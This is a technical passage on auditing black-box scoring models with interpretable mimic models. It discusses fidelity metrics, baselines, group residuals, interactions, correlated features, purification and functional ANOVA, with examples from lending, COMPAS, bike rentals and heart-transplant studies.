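Equal accuracy does not establish that a copy is faithful to the original. In *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms*, Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues (2026) converted five models that predict death within a year of a heart transplant into nomograms, charts on which a clinician adds up points for each risk factor. They took the shape of each effect from the original model but used real outcomes to choose and weight the effects. They developed the nomograms on transplants from 2000 to 2019 and tested them on 9,255 patients from 2020 to 2022. Each full-length nomogram kept more than 90% of the amount by which its original's AUC exceeded 0.5. On the later patients, the neural network and its nomogram had AUCs of 0.645 and 0.646.

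These figures measure how well each model ranks patients by their real outcomes, not whether a nomogram and its original give the same patient the same risk. Two models can have equal AUCs and be wrong about different people. Converting IMPACT, a published risk score, to a nomogram raised its AUC from 0.619 to 0.630. A clinician would welcome that gain, but it means the nomogram does not reproduce some of the score's mistakes, which an auditor might want to study.

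The test's design is still worth copying because the nomograms were tested on a different mix of patients from the one they were fitted to. The share of patients in intensive care before their transplant rose from 29.5% in the training years to 55.1% in the test years. An auditor whose loan records include dates can test fidelity in the same way, by fitting the mimic model to earlier applicants and comparing its predictions with the lender's scores for later ones.

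### Scale and baselines

An RMSE means little without the spread of the scores. Suppose the copy of the lender's score has an RMSE of 6 points. If the scores have a standard deviation of 20, guessing the average for everyone gives an RMSE of 20, and the copy's R-squared is 0.91. If the lender scores almost everyone between 50 and 70, the standard deviation might be 7. The same RMSE of 6 then gives an R-squared of 0.27, and the copy is hardly better than guessing the average.

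Agreement on decisions needs a constant baseline too. If the lender approves 90% of applicants, a copy that approves everyone agrees with the lender 90% of the time. A copy with 94% agreement lowers the disagreement rate from 10% to 6%, a reduction of only 40%.

To help find the source of the error, the auditor trains two more baselines on the same scores, cases and features as the GAM. Comparing the GAM with a linear model shows how much its curves improve the fit over straight lines. A flexible learner, such as a random forest, shows roughly how well any model could predict the score from those features. If the forest predicts the score much better than the GAM, the score probably contains interactions that the GAM lacks. If the forest does no better, the error is more likely to come from missing features or too few cases.

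In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan and colleagues report the linear and random forest baselines alongside their GAMs. The table gives the RMSE for three of their scores.

| Score and range | Linear model | GAM | GAM with pairs | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club (2–36) | 3.27 | 2.60 | 2.52 | 2.48 |
| Chicago Police (0–500) | 17.4 | 17.2 | 16.5 | 14.0 |
| Stop-and-Frisk (0–5) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

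Compared against random forests, the Lending Club copy appears better than the Chicago copy with pair terms, even though its error is a larger share of the possible range (7.4% against 3.3%). For Lending Club, the GAM with pairs achieves 95% of the forest's improvement over the linear model, and the remaining difference is within the variation between data splits. For Chicago, it achieves only 26%, and its squared error is 39% higher than the forest's. The Chicago table therefore contains information about the score that the curves and pair surfaces do not capture. This information could come from interactions among three or more features, or from pairs that the program did not select.

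Stop-and-Frisk, the weapon-possession score, is a weighted sum of three yes/no features, so a GAM can copy it exactly. The forest had a small error even on this simple rule, so a flexible learner's accuracy is not a true upper limit on how closely a score can be copied. For COMPAS, neither the linear model nor the forest improved on the GAM's RMSE of about 2.

*Distill-and-Compare* does not report the error of a constant baseline, so a reader cannot convert its RMSEs into R-squared. An auditor can avoid this problem by reporting the standard deviation of the scores next to every RMSE.

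The auditor should also measure fidelity on the scale of the final comparison. The earlier lender's score has a nonlinear relation to risk, and a 5-point error matters far more between 60 and 80 than between 20 and 40, but an RMSE in raw points gives both errors the same weight.

Clipping probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 before converting them to log-odds can distort the measure. In one data set in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026), 60% of the predictions were exactly 0 or 1. The clipping limits then accounted for most of the variance in the log-odds, and an additive summary had an R-squared of −2.11, far worse than always predicting the average. Selbæk and Hammer advise reporting the share of predictions at 0 or 1.

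### Distilled curves and other curves

Distillation is one of several ways to get a curve for each feature. Partial dependence gives the average prediction with one feature held at a chosen value. Shapley values divide a single prediction among its features, crediting each with the average change in the prediction when its value becomes known, over all the orders in which the features could become known. The auditor can form a curve by averaging a feature's Shapley values over all cases with the same value of that feature. A gradient method multiplies each feature's value by the slope of the model's output with respect to that feature, then averages in the same way.

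Unlike distillation, partial dependence and Shapley values require free querying, and gradients require the internals of the model.

In *Learning Global Additive Explanations*, Tan and colleagues compared the methods on neural networks with two layers of 512 units. They added up each method's curves to predict the network's own output on test cases. The five data sets covered bicycle rentals (Bikeshare), a loan risk score, telescope signals (Magic), deaths from pneumonia, and credit risk (FICO). The table gives fidelity as RMSE, which is in log-odds for the last three data sets, so figures are comparable only within a column.

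| Curves | Bikeshare | Loan score | Magic | Pneumonia | FICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled, trees | 0.92 | 1.74 | 1.78 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Distilled, splines | 0.92 | 1.71 | 1.75 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Partial dependence | 0.94 | 3.85 | 3.17 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Averaged Shapley values | 0.96 | 4.83 | 2.15 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Averaged gradients | 1.20 | 5.93 | 2.93 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

The distilled curves had the lowest error on every data set. The margin was tiny for Bikeshare and FICO but large for the loan score, where partial dependence had more than twice the error. This is unsurprising, because distillation minimizes the error reported in the table and the other methods do not. The result shows that distilled curves copy the model more closely, but not that they describe each feature's effect more accurately.

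Averaging the Shapley values into curves makes them less accurate. For a single case, they add up to the model's prediction by construction. Used one case at a time, they predicted real bicycle rentals with an RMSE of 0.37, about the same as the network's 0.38. The averaged curves had an RMSE of 1.02.

Fidelity also depends on the model being audited. When the network had a single layer of 8 units, the tree-based copy's error fell from 0.92 to 0.64 on Bikeshare and from 1.74 to 1.15 on the loan score, but rose from 0.15 to 0.21 on FICO.

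The Bikeshare results show why an audit report must specify which kind of error it gives. Adding pair terms lowered RMSE from 0.98 to 0.60, as noted in the previous section. Tan and colleagues measured both figures against the real number of rentals, so the drop is a gain in accuracy. The comparable fidelity figure without pair terms is 0.92, and neither version of the study gives one with pair terms.

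A rough estimate is possible, though. If the network's own errors are unrelated to the places where the copy departs from it, the squared errors add up, so that

(copy's error against rentals)² = (network's error against rentals)² + (copy's error against network)²

Without pair terms, this gives a fidelity of √(0.98² − 0.38²) = 0.90, close to the measured 0.92. With pair terms, it gives √(0.60² − 0.38²) = 0.46, so the pair terms may have halved the distance between the copy and the network. But the assumption can fail. For the loan score, the same calculation gives 1.37, against a measured 1.74.

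The pair terms help so much because the effect of the hour depends on whether it is a working day. On working days, demand peaks from 7 to 9 a.m. and from 5 to 7 p.m. On other days, it peaks between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m. A single curve for the hour averages the two patterns, so it doesn't match either of them.

A more faithful copy is useful only if people can read it. On Bikeshare, a decision tree needed six levels and 64 leaves to match the fidelity of the one-feature curves, and it was hard to read even on a screen. Tan and colleagues gave 24 people with some training in machine learning either five curves or a four-level tree of similar accuracy. Of those who saw the curves, 42% described the rush-hour demand and 33% spotted an error in the data that made demand look lower in spring than in winter. Of those who saw the tree, none described the rush hour and 8% spotted the error. But in a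 smaller test with only two features, everyone who had the tree correctly worked out how a prediction changes when a feature changes, compared with 14% of those who had the curves. The groups were small, so the percentages are rough.

### The best additive summary

The black-box model limits the fidelity of a sum of curves, however well the curves are fitted. Selbæk and Hammer give the exact limit when the features are independent, meaning that the value of one feature carries no information about the others.

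Write f for the black-box model and PDⱼ(xⱼ) for its partial dependence on feature j. Centering each curve means subtracting the average prediction, f̄:

cⱼ(xⱼ) = PDⱼ(xⱼ) − f̄

The additive summary is the average prediction plus the centered curves:

g(x) = f̄ + c₁(x₁) + … + cₚ(xₚ)

According to their theorem, if the features are independent, no other sum of one-feature functions has a smaller mean squared error against f. The argument has three steps:

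1. Partial dependence sets a feature to a value in every case. An alternative is to pick out only the cases that already have that value. With independent features both give the same average, because the other features have the same distribution either way.
2. It follows that the remainder, f − g, averages zero among the cases that share any one value of any one feature.
3. A remainder with this property has no correlation with any function of a single feature. Changing the curves therefore adds error and removes none.

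The remainder consists entirely of interactions. The additive share is the fraction of the model's variance that g reproduces:

additive share = 1 − E[(f − g)²] / Var(f)

Here E stands for the average over all cases.

For example, let f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The partial dependence at x₁ = 1 is the average of 1 + x₂ + x₂ over the two values of x₂, which is 1. At x₁ = −1, it is the average of −1 + x₂ − x₂, which is −1. The curve for x₁ is therefore x₁, and by symmetry the curve for x₂ is x₂. The average of f is 0, so the best additive summary is x₁ + x₂.

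| x₁ | x₂ | f | Sum of curves | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

The variance of f is (9 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 3 and the mean squared error is 1, so the additive share is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. Although this is the best possible additive summary, every prediction is off by 1. It also gives different values to three kinds of case for which the model gives the same output.

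The debt-and-income rule from the previous section is the same example on another scale, so its additive share is also 2/3. More data or longer fitting would not improve an additive copy of this rule, but adding one pair term for debt and income would make it exact.

The curves in the example are still correct as averages. Moving x₁ from −1 to 1 raises f by 4 when x₂ is 1 and by 0 when x₂ is −1, and the curve shows the average increase, 2. Imperfect fidelity therefore weakens a claim about the average effect of age less than it weakens a claim about a particular applicant.

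### When the features depend on each other

The theorem requires independent features, which are rare in real data. Suppose f = x₁x₂, where both features vary evenly around zero and are almost identical. The partial dependence on x₁ is x₁ times the average of x₂, which is zero, and the same holds for x₂ by symmetry. Both curves are therefore flat, and the additive share calculated from them is 0. Yet f is nearly x₁², so a function of x₁ alone reproduces it almost perfectly.

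Selbæk and Hammer found that such failures are common. They trained random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines on 13 real data sets and summarized each model by adding up its curves. Besides partial dependence, they took curves from Shapley values and two other explanation methods. For every combination of data set, model and method, they compared the summary's R-squared with the supposed ceiling from partial dependence. Excluding partial dependence itself, the summary's R-squared exceeded that ceiling in 48% of the combinations.

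When features are dependent, a best additive summary still exists, but partial dependence no longer recovers it. A fitted GAM can still approximate it, because fitting minimizes the error over the cases as they occur, including the correlations between features. The auditor can therefore estimate the additive share with the test-set R-squared of a GAM whose terms each use one feature. Apart from sampling error, this estimate can be too low if the fit is imperfect, but not too high.

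An auditor who can query the model can easily test for dependence between features by multiplying each partial dependence curve by a fitted constant. If the features are independent, this cannot improve the summary, so any real gain is a sign of dependence. On synthetic data with independent features, the gain stayed within 0.4% of zero for three of the four kinds of model. It was 4% to 18% when all features had a correlation of 0.6 with each other, and 4% to 59% when the correlation was 0.85. Random forests showed small losses even with independent features, so the auditor needs a reference value for each kind of model.

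The paper's conclusion that ignoring dependence typically lowers R-squared by only 1% to 2% comes from synthetic data with a correlation of 0.3. On the paper's real data sets, the multipliers raised the average R-squared of partial dependence from 0.702 to 0.805, a gain of about 15%, so the loss in practice seems to be considerably larger.

They also fitted a spline GAM directly to the real outcomes, not to the models' predictions. Its average AUC on the yes/no tasks was 0.900, compared with 0.917 for the black-box models, 0.895 for the sum of Shapley curves and 0.890 for the sum of partial dependence curves. These figures measure accuracy, and the study gives no fidelity figure for the spline GAM.

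### Errors in particular groups

A copy can have a high overall R-squared and still be inaccurate for a small group. Suppose the copy's RMSE is 3 points for 98% of applicants and 20 points for the other 2%. The overall mean squared error is 0.98 × 9 + 0.02 × 400 = 16.8, so the overall RMSE is 4.1. If the scores have a standard deviation of 20, the R-squared is 0.96, about the same as the average for Liu and Yang's copies of stroke models. But guessing the average score for every applicant would also give an RMSE of 20, so the copy does no better than that for the 2%.

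To find such groups, the auditor computes the residual, S(x) − m(x), for every test case, then reports the number of cases, the average residual and the RMSE for each group. A positive average means the copy scores the group too low.

Averaging residuals by one feature at a time is not enough. A GAM trained with squared error leaves residuals that average close to zero at each value of each of its features, because otherwise shifting the curve at that value would reduce the error. In the example above, the residuals for x₁ = 1 are 1 and −1, which average zero although both predictions are wrong. For the same reason, if race is a feature of the mimic model, the average residual for each large racial group will be near zero even if the copy is poor. The RMSE within each group is more informative, as is the average residual for combinations of features, such as age and income or race and age.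 Features that the mimic model does not contain are also worth checking.

The auditor can also group cases by the copy's prediction, but should not group them by the black-box score. An imperfect copy reproduces only part of the variation in the scores, so it almost always predicts too low for the cases with the highest scores and too high for those with the lowest. A table grouped by black-box score would show this pattern even if the copy fit every group equally well.

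Someone who does not know which groups to suspect can train a shallow decision tree on the residuals, which will split off the regions where the copy's errors are largest. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) describes a related program called GUIDE, which uses only the signs of the residuals. It tests whether positive and negative residuals are unevenly distributed over the values of each feature, then runs similar tests on pairs of features. Suppose the test set has 80 applicants under 25 with high incomes, and the copy scores 60 of them too low. If errors in both directions were equally likely, the expected number would be 40, with a standard deviation of 4.5, so the imbalance is unlikely to be due to chance. In the example with x₁ and x₂, only the test on the pair would find the pattern.

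A search over many groups will also turn up some by chance, so the auditor should look for groups in one half of the test set and confirm them in the other.

The copy's match to the original is hardest to check in small groups, where errors are also most likely to go unnoticed. Of the 31 Asian defendants in the COMPAS data, a test set with 15% of the cases would include about five. To use all the data, the auditor can divide the cases into, say, ten parts and fit the copy ten times, each time leaving out one part and predicting its scores. Every case then has a residual from a copy that was not trained on it. With only 31 people, the result is still imprecise, and an honest auditor would report that they cannot confirm how well the copy matches the original in that group.

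A close match in every group does not show that the copy relies on the same features as the original. Mairhöfer and colleagues stress that a copy can reproduce a model's predictions from different features. For example, a copy of a lender's model might use length of credit history where the original uses age, and its residuals would be small as long as the two are closely correlated.

### Should anyone explain a black box at all?

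The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models rather than opaque ones explained afterwards. By this argument, an imperfect mimic model misrepresents the original for some inputs, and a reader cannot tell which ones from its curves. A perfect copy would make the black box unnecessary. A lender who explains a refusal with an imperfect copy may give the applicant reasons that had no part in the decision. This cannot happen when the lender decides with an interpretable model, because its curves produce the decision. Tan and colleagues add that researchers have deliberately built biased models whose explanations looked harmless.

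The objection is strong against a lender that chooses to deploy a black box and explain it with a copy, but weaker against an audit, because the auditor did not choose the lender's model and cannot replace it. Advice to use another model next year does not explain the scores today's applicants received. The auditor also does not use the copy to decide anyone's loan. If a curve shows a penalty that is not in the lender's score, the auditor only has to do some further checking. The opposite error is more serious, because the auditor may clear a score that penalizes a small group if the copy fails to reproduce that penalty. Checking residuals by group reduces this risk but does not remove it.

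An audit can supply evidence for Rudin's recommendation. The outcome model is an interpretable model of the same risk, so if it predicts defaults as well as the lender's score does, the lender has little reason to keep the score secret or complex.

Selbæk and Hammer think their results favor the black box. Its average AUC is 0.917 and the spline GAM's is 0.900, so out of 1,000 pairs of one positive and one negative case, the black box ranks 83 in the wrong order and the GAM ranks 100. The sum of Shapley curves predicts nearly as well as the GAM. They infer that a user can keep the black box's accuracy and lose little of what an interpretable model would have shown. They also acknowledge that the dispute depends partly on things a fidelity figure does not measure, such as whether people can contest a decision.

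The paper attributes the black box's advantage over the GAM to interactions, which a sum of one-feature curves leaves out. This weakens the paper's inference, because the GAM does not explain the part of the model that justified using a black box. Pair terms, which the GAM lacked, might have closed some of the gap.

The gap does not appear on every task. In the heart-transplant study by Pigot and colleagues, the best black-box model had an AUC of 0.646 on the later patients, compared with 0.645 for a GAM trained directly on the outcomes and 0.647 for an Explainable Boosting Machine with pair terms. Pigot and colleagues set no margin for declaring models equivalent, but they agree with Rudin and conclude that this task did not require a black box.

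## Reading the curves when features interact or correlate

A mimic model can reproduce the black-box model's scores almost exactly and still have a misleading curve for one feature. High fidelity shows that the terms have the right sum, but an auditor reads them one at a time. Different sets of curves can have the same or nearly the same sum.

### Several sets of curves for the same scores

Take again the lender's rule that adds 10 points for applicants with both heavy debt and a low income. Suppose the four combinations of debt and income are equally common. A GAM with a pair term can express this rule in at least two ways:

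| Debt, income | Points | Version A: curves + pair term | Version B: constant + debt + income + pair term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light, high | 0 | 0 + 0 | 2.5 − 2.5 − 2.5 + 2.5 |
| Heavy, high | 0 | 0 + 0 | 2.5 + 2.5 − 2.5 − 2.5 |
| Light, low | 0 | 0 + 0 | 2.5 − 2.5 + 2.5 − 2.5 |
| Heavy, low | 10 | 0 + 10 | 2.5 + 2.5 + 2.5 + 2.5 |

The debt curve is flat in version A, while in version B heavy debt adds 5 points compared with light debt. Both versions make identical predictions, so they score the same on any measure of fidelity.

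Correlation creates a similar freedom between single-feature curves. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, describe the general case, called concurvity. It occurs when some function of one feature is close to a sum of functions of the others:

g₁(x₁) ≈ g₂(x₂) + … + gₚ(xₚ)

When features correlate, a function g₁ of the first feature may nearly equal the sum of functions g₂ to gₚ of the others. Adding a multiple of g₁ to the first feature's curve and subtracting the same multiple of g₂ to gₚ from the other curves then hardly changes the predictions. For example, if almost all applicants with long credit histories are older, part of a penalty for youth can move from the age curve into the credit history curve.

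### How an interaction enters the curves

A GAM without pair terms has nowhere to put an interaction except in its single-feature curves. Tan and colleagues studied the result in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* with a synthetic function, F2. Its features are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. F2 is a sum of one-feature functions plus three interactions:

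x₁x₂ + |x₃|^(2|x₄|) + sec(x₃x₅x₆)

The feature x₄ also has an effect of its own, exp(−2x₄²). Because the features are independent, the best curve for x₄ is the average of F2 at each value of x₄, apart from a constant. The second interaction contributes to that average as follows:

1. Hold x₄ fixed. Since x₃ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, its absolute value t is spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. The average of the interaction is then ∫₀¹ t^(2|x₄|) dt = 1/(2|x₄| + 1).
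3. The curve for x₄ is therefore exp(−2x₄²) + 1/(2|x₄| + 1).

This curve falls from 2 at x₄ = 0 to 0.47 at x₄ = ±1. The interaction accounts for 0.67 of that 1.53 drop. It also gives the curve a sharp point at zero, where x₄'s own effect is smooth. The interaction adds to the curve for x₃ as well, and the two curves together absorb about 93% of the interaction's variance. An auditor who saw only the curves would have no reason to suspect that x₃ and x₄ interact.

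The product x₁x₂ does not change the curves. At any fixed x₁, its average is x₁ times the average of x₂, which is zero. The curve for x₁ therefore stays at 3x₁, and the curve for x₂ stays at x₂³. But the true slope of F2 with respect to x₁ is 3 + x₂, which ranges from 2 to 4. The curve for x₂ is flat near x₂ = 0, although raising x₂ there increases F2 when x₁ is positive and decreases it when x₁ is negative.

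The cancellation depends on the data as well as the formula. If x₂ ran from 0 to 1 instead, its average would be 0.5, and the curve for x₁ would steepen from 3x₁ to 3.5x₁. A curve from a lender's scores can also change when the mix of applicants changes, even if the lender doesn't change the model.

Tan and colleagues trained a neural network on 50,000 cases from F2 and drew its curves using distillation, partial dependence and averaged Shapley values. For x₃, x₄ and x₅, all three methods gave curves closer to the averages with the interactions included than to the features' own effects. For x₁ and x₂, the curves looked like the features' own effects, as expected from the calculation. The methods differed slightly, and Tan and colleagues conclude that all the allocations are valid.

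In theory, the three methods should agree exactly on F2. The interaction is what remains after subtracting the averages for each feature. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for a single case, partial dependence gives a feature none of this remainder, while Shapley values give each of two interacting features half. When features are independent, the remainder averages zero at every value of each feature, as the previous section showed, so averaged Shapley values match partial dependence and the best additive copy. The small differences in the experiment therefore come from estimation, such as the steps in tree-based curves.

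With correlated features the methods have different targets. Suppose a model computes x₁x₂, and both features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9:

| Method | Curve for each feature, apart from a constant | R-squared of the summed curves |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0 | 0 |
| Averaged Shapley values | 0.45x² | 0.980 |
| Distilled GAM | 0.497x² | 0.989 |

Partial dependence is flat, as it was for the two nearly identical features in the previous section. But among real cases with a given x₁, x₂ averages 0.9x₁, so the product x₁x₂ averages 0.9x₁². Averaged Shapley values assign half of this to each feature. The GAM fits both curves jointly, which gives x₁² a coefficient of 0.9/(1 + 0.9²). The flat curve correctly describes the average effect of changing x₁ alone, while the distilled curve best reproduces the scores of real cases, so the auditor has to decide which of these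 a claim is about.

Laberge and colleagues prove that if partial dependence and Shapley values differ for individual cases, the model must contain interactions. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove that if the model is a GAM without interactions, the usual Shapley values recover its curves exactly, however strongly the features depend on each other. Both results apply to values computed on the black-box model itself, so they help only an auditor who can query it.

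### How correlated features share an effect

Correlated features can make the curves misleading even when the black-box model has no interactions. The bicycle-rental data include temperature and "feeling temperature", which have a correlation of 0.988. Tan and colleagues doubled the number of rentals in every record with a temperature between 15 and 18, regardless of the feeling temperature. They trained a new network on the altered data and distilled it. The temperature curve gained a bump in that range, but so did the curve for feeling temperature.

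For contrast, they added 1.0 to the target wherever humidity was between 55 and 65. Humidity's highest correlation with another feature is 0.346, with wind speed, and they reported no spillover from this change.

The second bump could come from the network or from the distillation. The network may have learned to use feeling temperature, since either feature predicts the extra rentals, in which case the copy is right. Or the network may have relied on temperature alone, and the copy spread the effect over both features. Tan and colleagues altered the labels and retrained the network, so they could not know which features the new network used. Their experiment shows that a curve can have a bump with no separate cause in the data, but not that distillation created the bump.

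A short calculation shows that distillation could have done so. Suppose the black-box model's score is simply x₁. Both x₁ and x₂ have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.988. A copy that splits the effect equally predicts (x₁ + x₂)/2, so its error is (x₁ − x₂)/2, which has a variance of

(1 + 1 − 2 × 0.988)/4 = 0.006

The copy has an R-squared of 0.994, yet it assigns half the effect to a feature the model never uses. A copy that used only x₂ would have an R-squared of about 0.976. At correlation r, the equal split leaves (1 − r)/2 of the variance unexplained. That is 5% at a correlation of 0.9 and 33% at 0.346, so a fidelity check would reveal the mistake for a feature like humidity but not for temperature.

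The correct copy has the smallest error, so a perfect fit to the scores would find it. In practice, boosting learns what the two features have in common long before it learns how they differ. Consider a simplified cyclic boosting procedure that fits a straight line to one feature at a time with a learning rate of 0.01:

| Rounds | Slope for x₁ (true value 1) | Slope for x₂ (true value 0) |
|---|---|---|
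| 300 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 3,000 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 20,000 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

After 300 rounds the copy has an R-squared above 0.99. If training ends once the validation error no longer improves noticeably, the effect will probably still be divided between the features. A new random seed would give much the same division, so a narrow spread across seeds does not show that the division is right.

### Moving single-feature effects out of pair terms

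For interactions, the usual remedy is to choose one standard version of the model. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, define a pure interaction as the part of a pair term that single-feature curves cannot express. Their algorithm moves everything else into the curves without changing any prediction. Starting from version A of the lender's rule, it works as follows:

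1. Write the pair term as a table with one row per debt level and one column per income level. The light-debt row is (0, 0) and the heavy-debt row is (0, 10), with high income first.
2. Subtract each row's average from the row and add it to the debt curve. The averages are 0 and 5, so the heavy-debt row becomes (−5, 5) and the debt curve rises by 5 for heavy debt.
3. Subtract each column's average and add it to the income curve. The averages are −2.5 and 2.5, and the table becomes (2.5, −2.5) and (−2.5, 2.5).
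4. Repeat until every row and column averages zero, then center the curves and move their averages into the constant.

Here, one pass is enough to produce version B. In general, the averages are weighted by the number of cases in each cell, so correcting the columns can disturb the rows and more passes may be needed. Lengerich and colleagues prove that the amount still to be moved shrinks rapidly as the passes continue.

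The income curve depends on how cases are weighted. If only 20% of applicants have heavy debt, and debt is unrelated to income, low income adds 10 points for only one in five low-income applicants, so the gap in the curve is 2 points instead of 5, although the rule is the same. Lengerich and colleagues regard the true distribution of cases as the correct weighting, but an auditor has to estimate it, and the estimate is poor for rare combinations of feature values.

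The correction can be large. Lengerich and colleagues fitted GAMs with pair terms to predict deaths among intensive-care patients. Their program fitted the single-feature curves first, which should have kept single-feature effects out of the pair terms. Purification made no visible difference to the curve for age, but it substantially changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen (a measure of waste in the blood), which took part in many interactions. Near a value of 50, the shape of that curve also depended on which weights they used. An auditor who read the original curve would have missed the part of the feature's effect that was in the pair terms.

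Before purification, the latitude-longitude term in a model of California house prices assigned the highest prices to locations in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this artifact, which arose because the effects of Los Angeles and San Francisco had spread along their latitudes and longitudes and met offshore.

Purification can make the curves more jagged, because it moves noise from the pair terms into them along with real effects. Lengerich and colleagues point out that this noise was already in the model. Purification leaves every prediction unchanged, so it cannot fix a copy that has split an effect between temperature and feeling temperature.

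### Decomposing a model with dependent features

Purification computes the standard version, which comes from functional ANOVA (functional analysis of variance). This method divides a function into a constant, one-feature curves, pair terms and terms for three or more features. When the features are independent, averaging the function at each value of a feature gives that feature's curve, and the pair terms then come from what remains.

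This recipe fails when features depend on each other. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) applies it to β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, where both features are standard normal with correlation ρ. The resulting curves are (β₁ + β₂ρ)x₁ for x₁ and (β₂ + β₁ρ)x₂ for x₂. For the model that uses only x₁, with a correlation of 0.988, the recipe gives x₂ a curve of 0.988x₂ and then has to add a false pair term of −0.988x₂ to cancel it.

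In 2007 Giles Hooker proposed a generalized functional ANOVA that avoids this. It requires each term to be uncorrelated, over the data's actual distribution, with every function of a smaller subset of that term's features. For example, a pair term for age and income must be uncorrelated with any function of age alone or income alone. The age and income curves can still correlate with each other, as they should if older applicants earn more. For the model that uses only x₁, this rule assigns the whole effect to x₁ and none to x₂.

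The calculation is harder, though, because the terms depend on one another and can't be computed one after the other, as *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) explains. Purification avoids this problem for models that are constant within bins, such as boosted trees. For continuous features, *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) constructs explicit building blocks for each term, so only their coefficients have to be estimated.

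Their result requires features with a bounded range and a joint density that stays above some positive minimum, so every combination of values must be possible. Loan data break this condition, because no 21-year-old has 20 years of credit history. The result also covers only continuous features, so it doesn't apply to yes/no ones.

A unique decomposition also does not correct a wrong copy. The functions x₁ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 each have their own correct decomposition, and the second function's consists of two equal curves. But the two functions give nearly the same scores on every case in the table, so it is hard for the auditor to tell them apart from those scores.

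### Grouping features and refitting

When the auditor cannot separate the effects of two features from the data, they can report the joint effect. In the example, raising x₁ and x₂ together by 1 raises both the true score and the half-and-half copy's score by 1. The sum of the two curves is therefore reliable, even though neither is reliable alone. For the lender, the auditor would compare typical combinations, such as a 22-year-old with two years of credit history and a 45-year-old with 20.

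Grouping features hides the distinction between them, which may be what matters most. It may be legitimate for a lender to penalize a short credit history but not youth, and a finding about "age or credit history" does not show which one the lender penalized.

Refitting with different learners tests whether a curve depends on the fitting method. In *The Quadrilateral Loss*, Di Cecco (2026) compared four ways of fitting an additive model to California house prices, three with neural networks and one with boosted trees. The curves agreed wherever data were plentiful and diverged at extreme values, where there were only a handful of districts. Di Cecco concludes that if two procedures disagree where data are dense, at least one has not converged.

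Agreement is weaker evidence when features correlate. In the same data, average rooms and average bedrooms have a correlation above 0.8, and Di Cecco attributes part of the agreement between their curves to the methods' shared bias toward smoothness. The auditor should therefore include learners that treat correlated features differently, such as greedy and cyclic boosting, which gave very different effects of race in the COMPAS data.

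A more direct test is to refit the copy without the first feature, then without the second, and compare fidelity. In the example, a copy without x₂ can match the model perfectly, while one without x₁ loses 2.4% of the variance. The auditor can measure a gap of that size if the scores contain no randomness and the rest of the copy is accurate.

Often neither of two related features gives a clearly better fit. Zhang and colleagues generated data in which the target depended on X₁, X₅ and X₆, and X₅ was the square of another feature, X₃, plus a little noise. A neural additive model, which learns each curve with a small neural network, had an RMSE of 0.528 with the correct three features and 0.539 with X₃ in place of X₅. That difference is about as large as the variation between random seeds, so someone who did not know the formula could easily have picked the wrong feature.

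Some programs handle correlated features by penalizing correlation between the fitted curves. If two features are identical, the penalized model uses one and drops the other, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the choice is arbitrary. An audit could therefore show a clear effect for age and a flat curve for credit history, or the reverse. When they tested the penalty on a function of two features with a correlation of 0.9, the curves became less correlated, but a nonlinear dependence remained. They recommend showing experts several models that fit about equally well. Reading several models takes longer but shows which conclusions depend on the choice of model.

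### Splitting the data into regions

An interaction can disappear when the auditor looks at the right subset of cases. Laberge and colleagues describe a model that returns x₀ when x₁ is at least 0, and x₂ otherwise, with independent features spread evenly between −1 and 1. Over all cases, the best curves are x₀/2, x₂/2 and a flat line for x₁, and they reproduce only half of the model's variance. If the auditor splits the cases at x₁ = 0, one straight line describes the model perfectly in each half.

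Their program, FD-Trees, searches for such splits automatically. It grows a decision tree, choosing each split to reduce the part of the model that a sum of curves doesn't capture. In this example it split at x₁ = 0.02, after which partial dependence and Shapley values agreed closely. It also increased the agreement between methods for random forests and boosted trees on six real data sets. The search needs the model's score for every pair of sampled cases with one feature exchanged, or about 3.6 million scores for 600 cases and ten features. An auditor without query access could train a flexible model on the scores they have and search that model instead.

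A single tree splits the data in the same way for every feature. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) introduces conditionally additive local models, or CALMs, which choose regions separately for each feature:

1. Train a flexible reference model.
2. For each feature, trace how each case's prediction changes as that feature varies. If the traces differ widely in shape, the feature interacts with others.
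3. Split the cases on the other features so that the traces within each region become more alike. Keep only the splits that noticeably improve a sum of curves as a copy of the reference model.
4. Fit one curve for each feature in each of its regions.

For bicycle rentals, the CALM has one curve for the hour on working days and another for days off. At 8 a.m., the hour adds 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. Humidity has only one curve because it does not interact with any other feature.

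On 24 data sets, CALMs were never clearly less accurate than an Explainable Boosting Machine without pair terms. They closed a median of 37% of the gap between that model and a black-box model in regression, and 31% in classification. Explainable Boosting Machines with pair terms were clearly more accurate than CALMs on 11 of the 24 data sets. CALMs added about eight curves on average, while the models with pair terms had 14 or 15 surfaces. In a user study, 25 people answered 54% of questions about the hour correctly from CALM plots and 34% from the surfaces and main curve. The study did not balance the order of the two formats, so practice may explain some of the difference.

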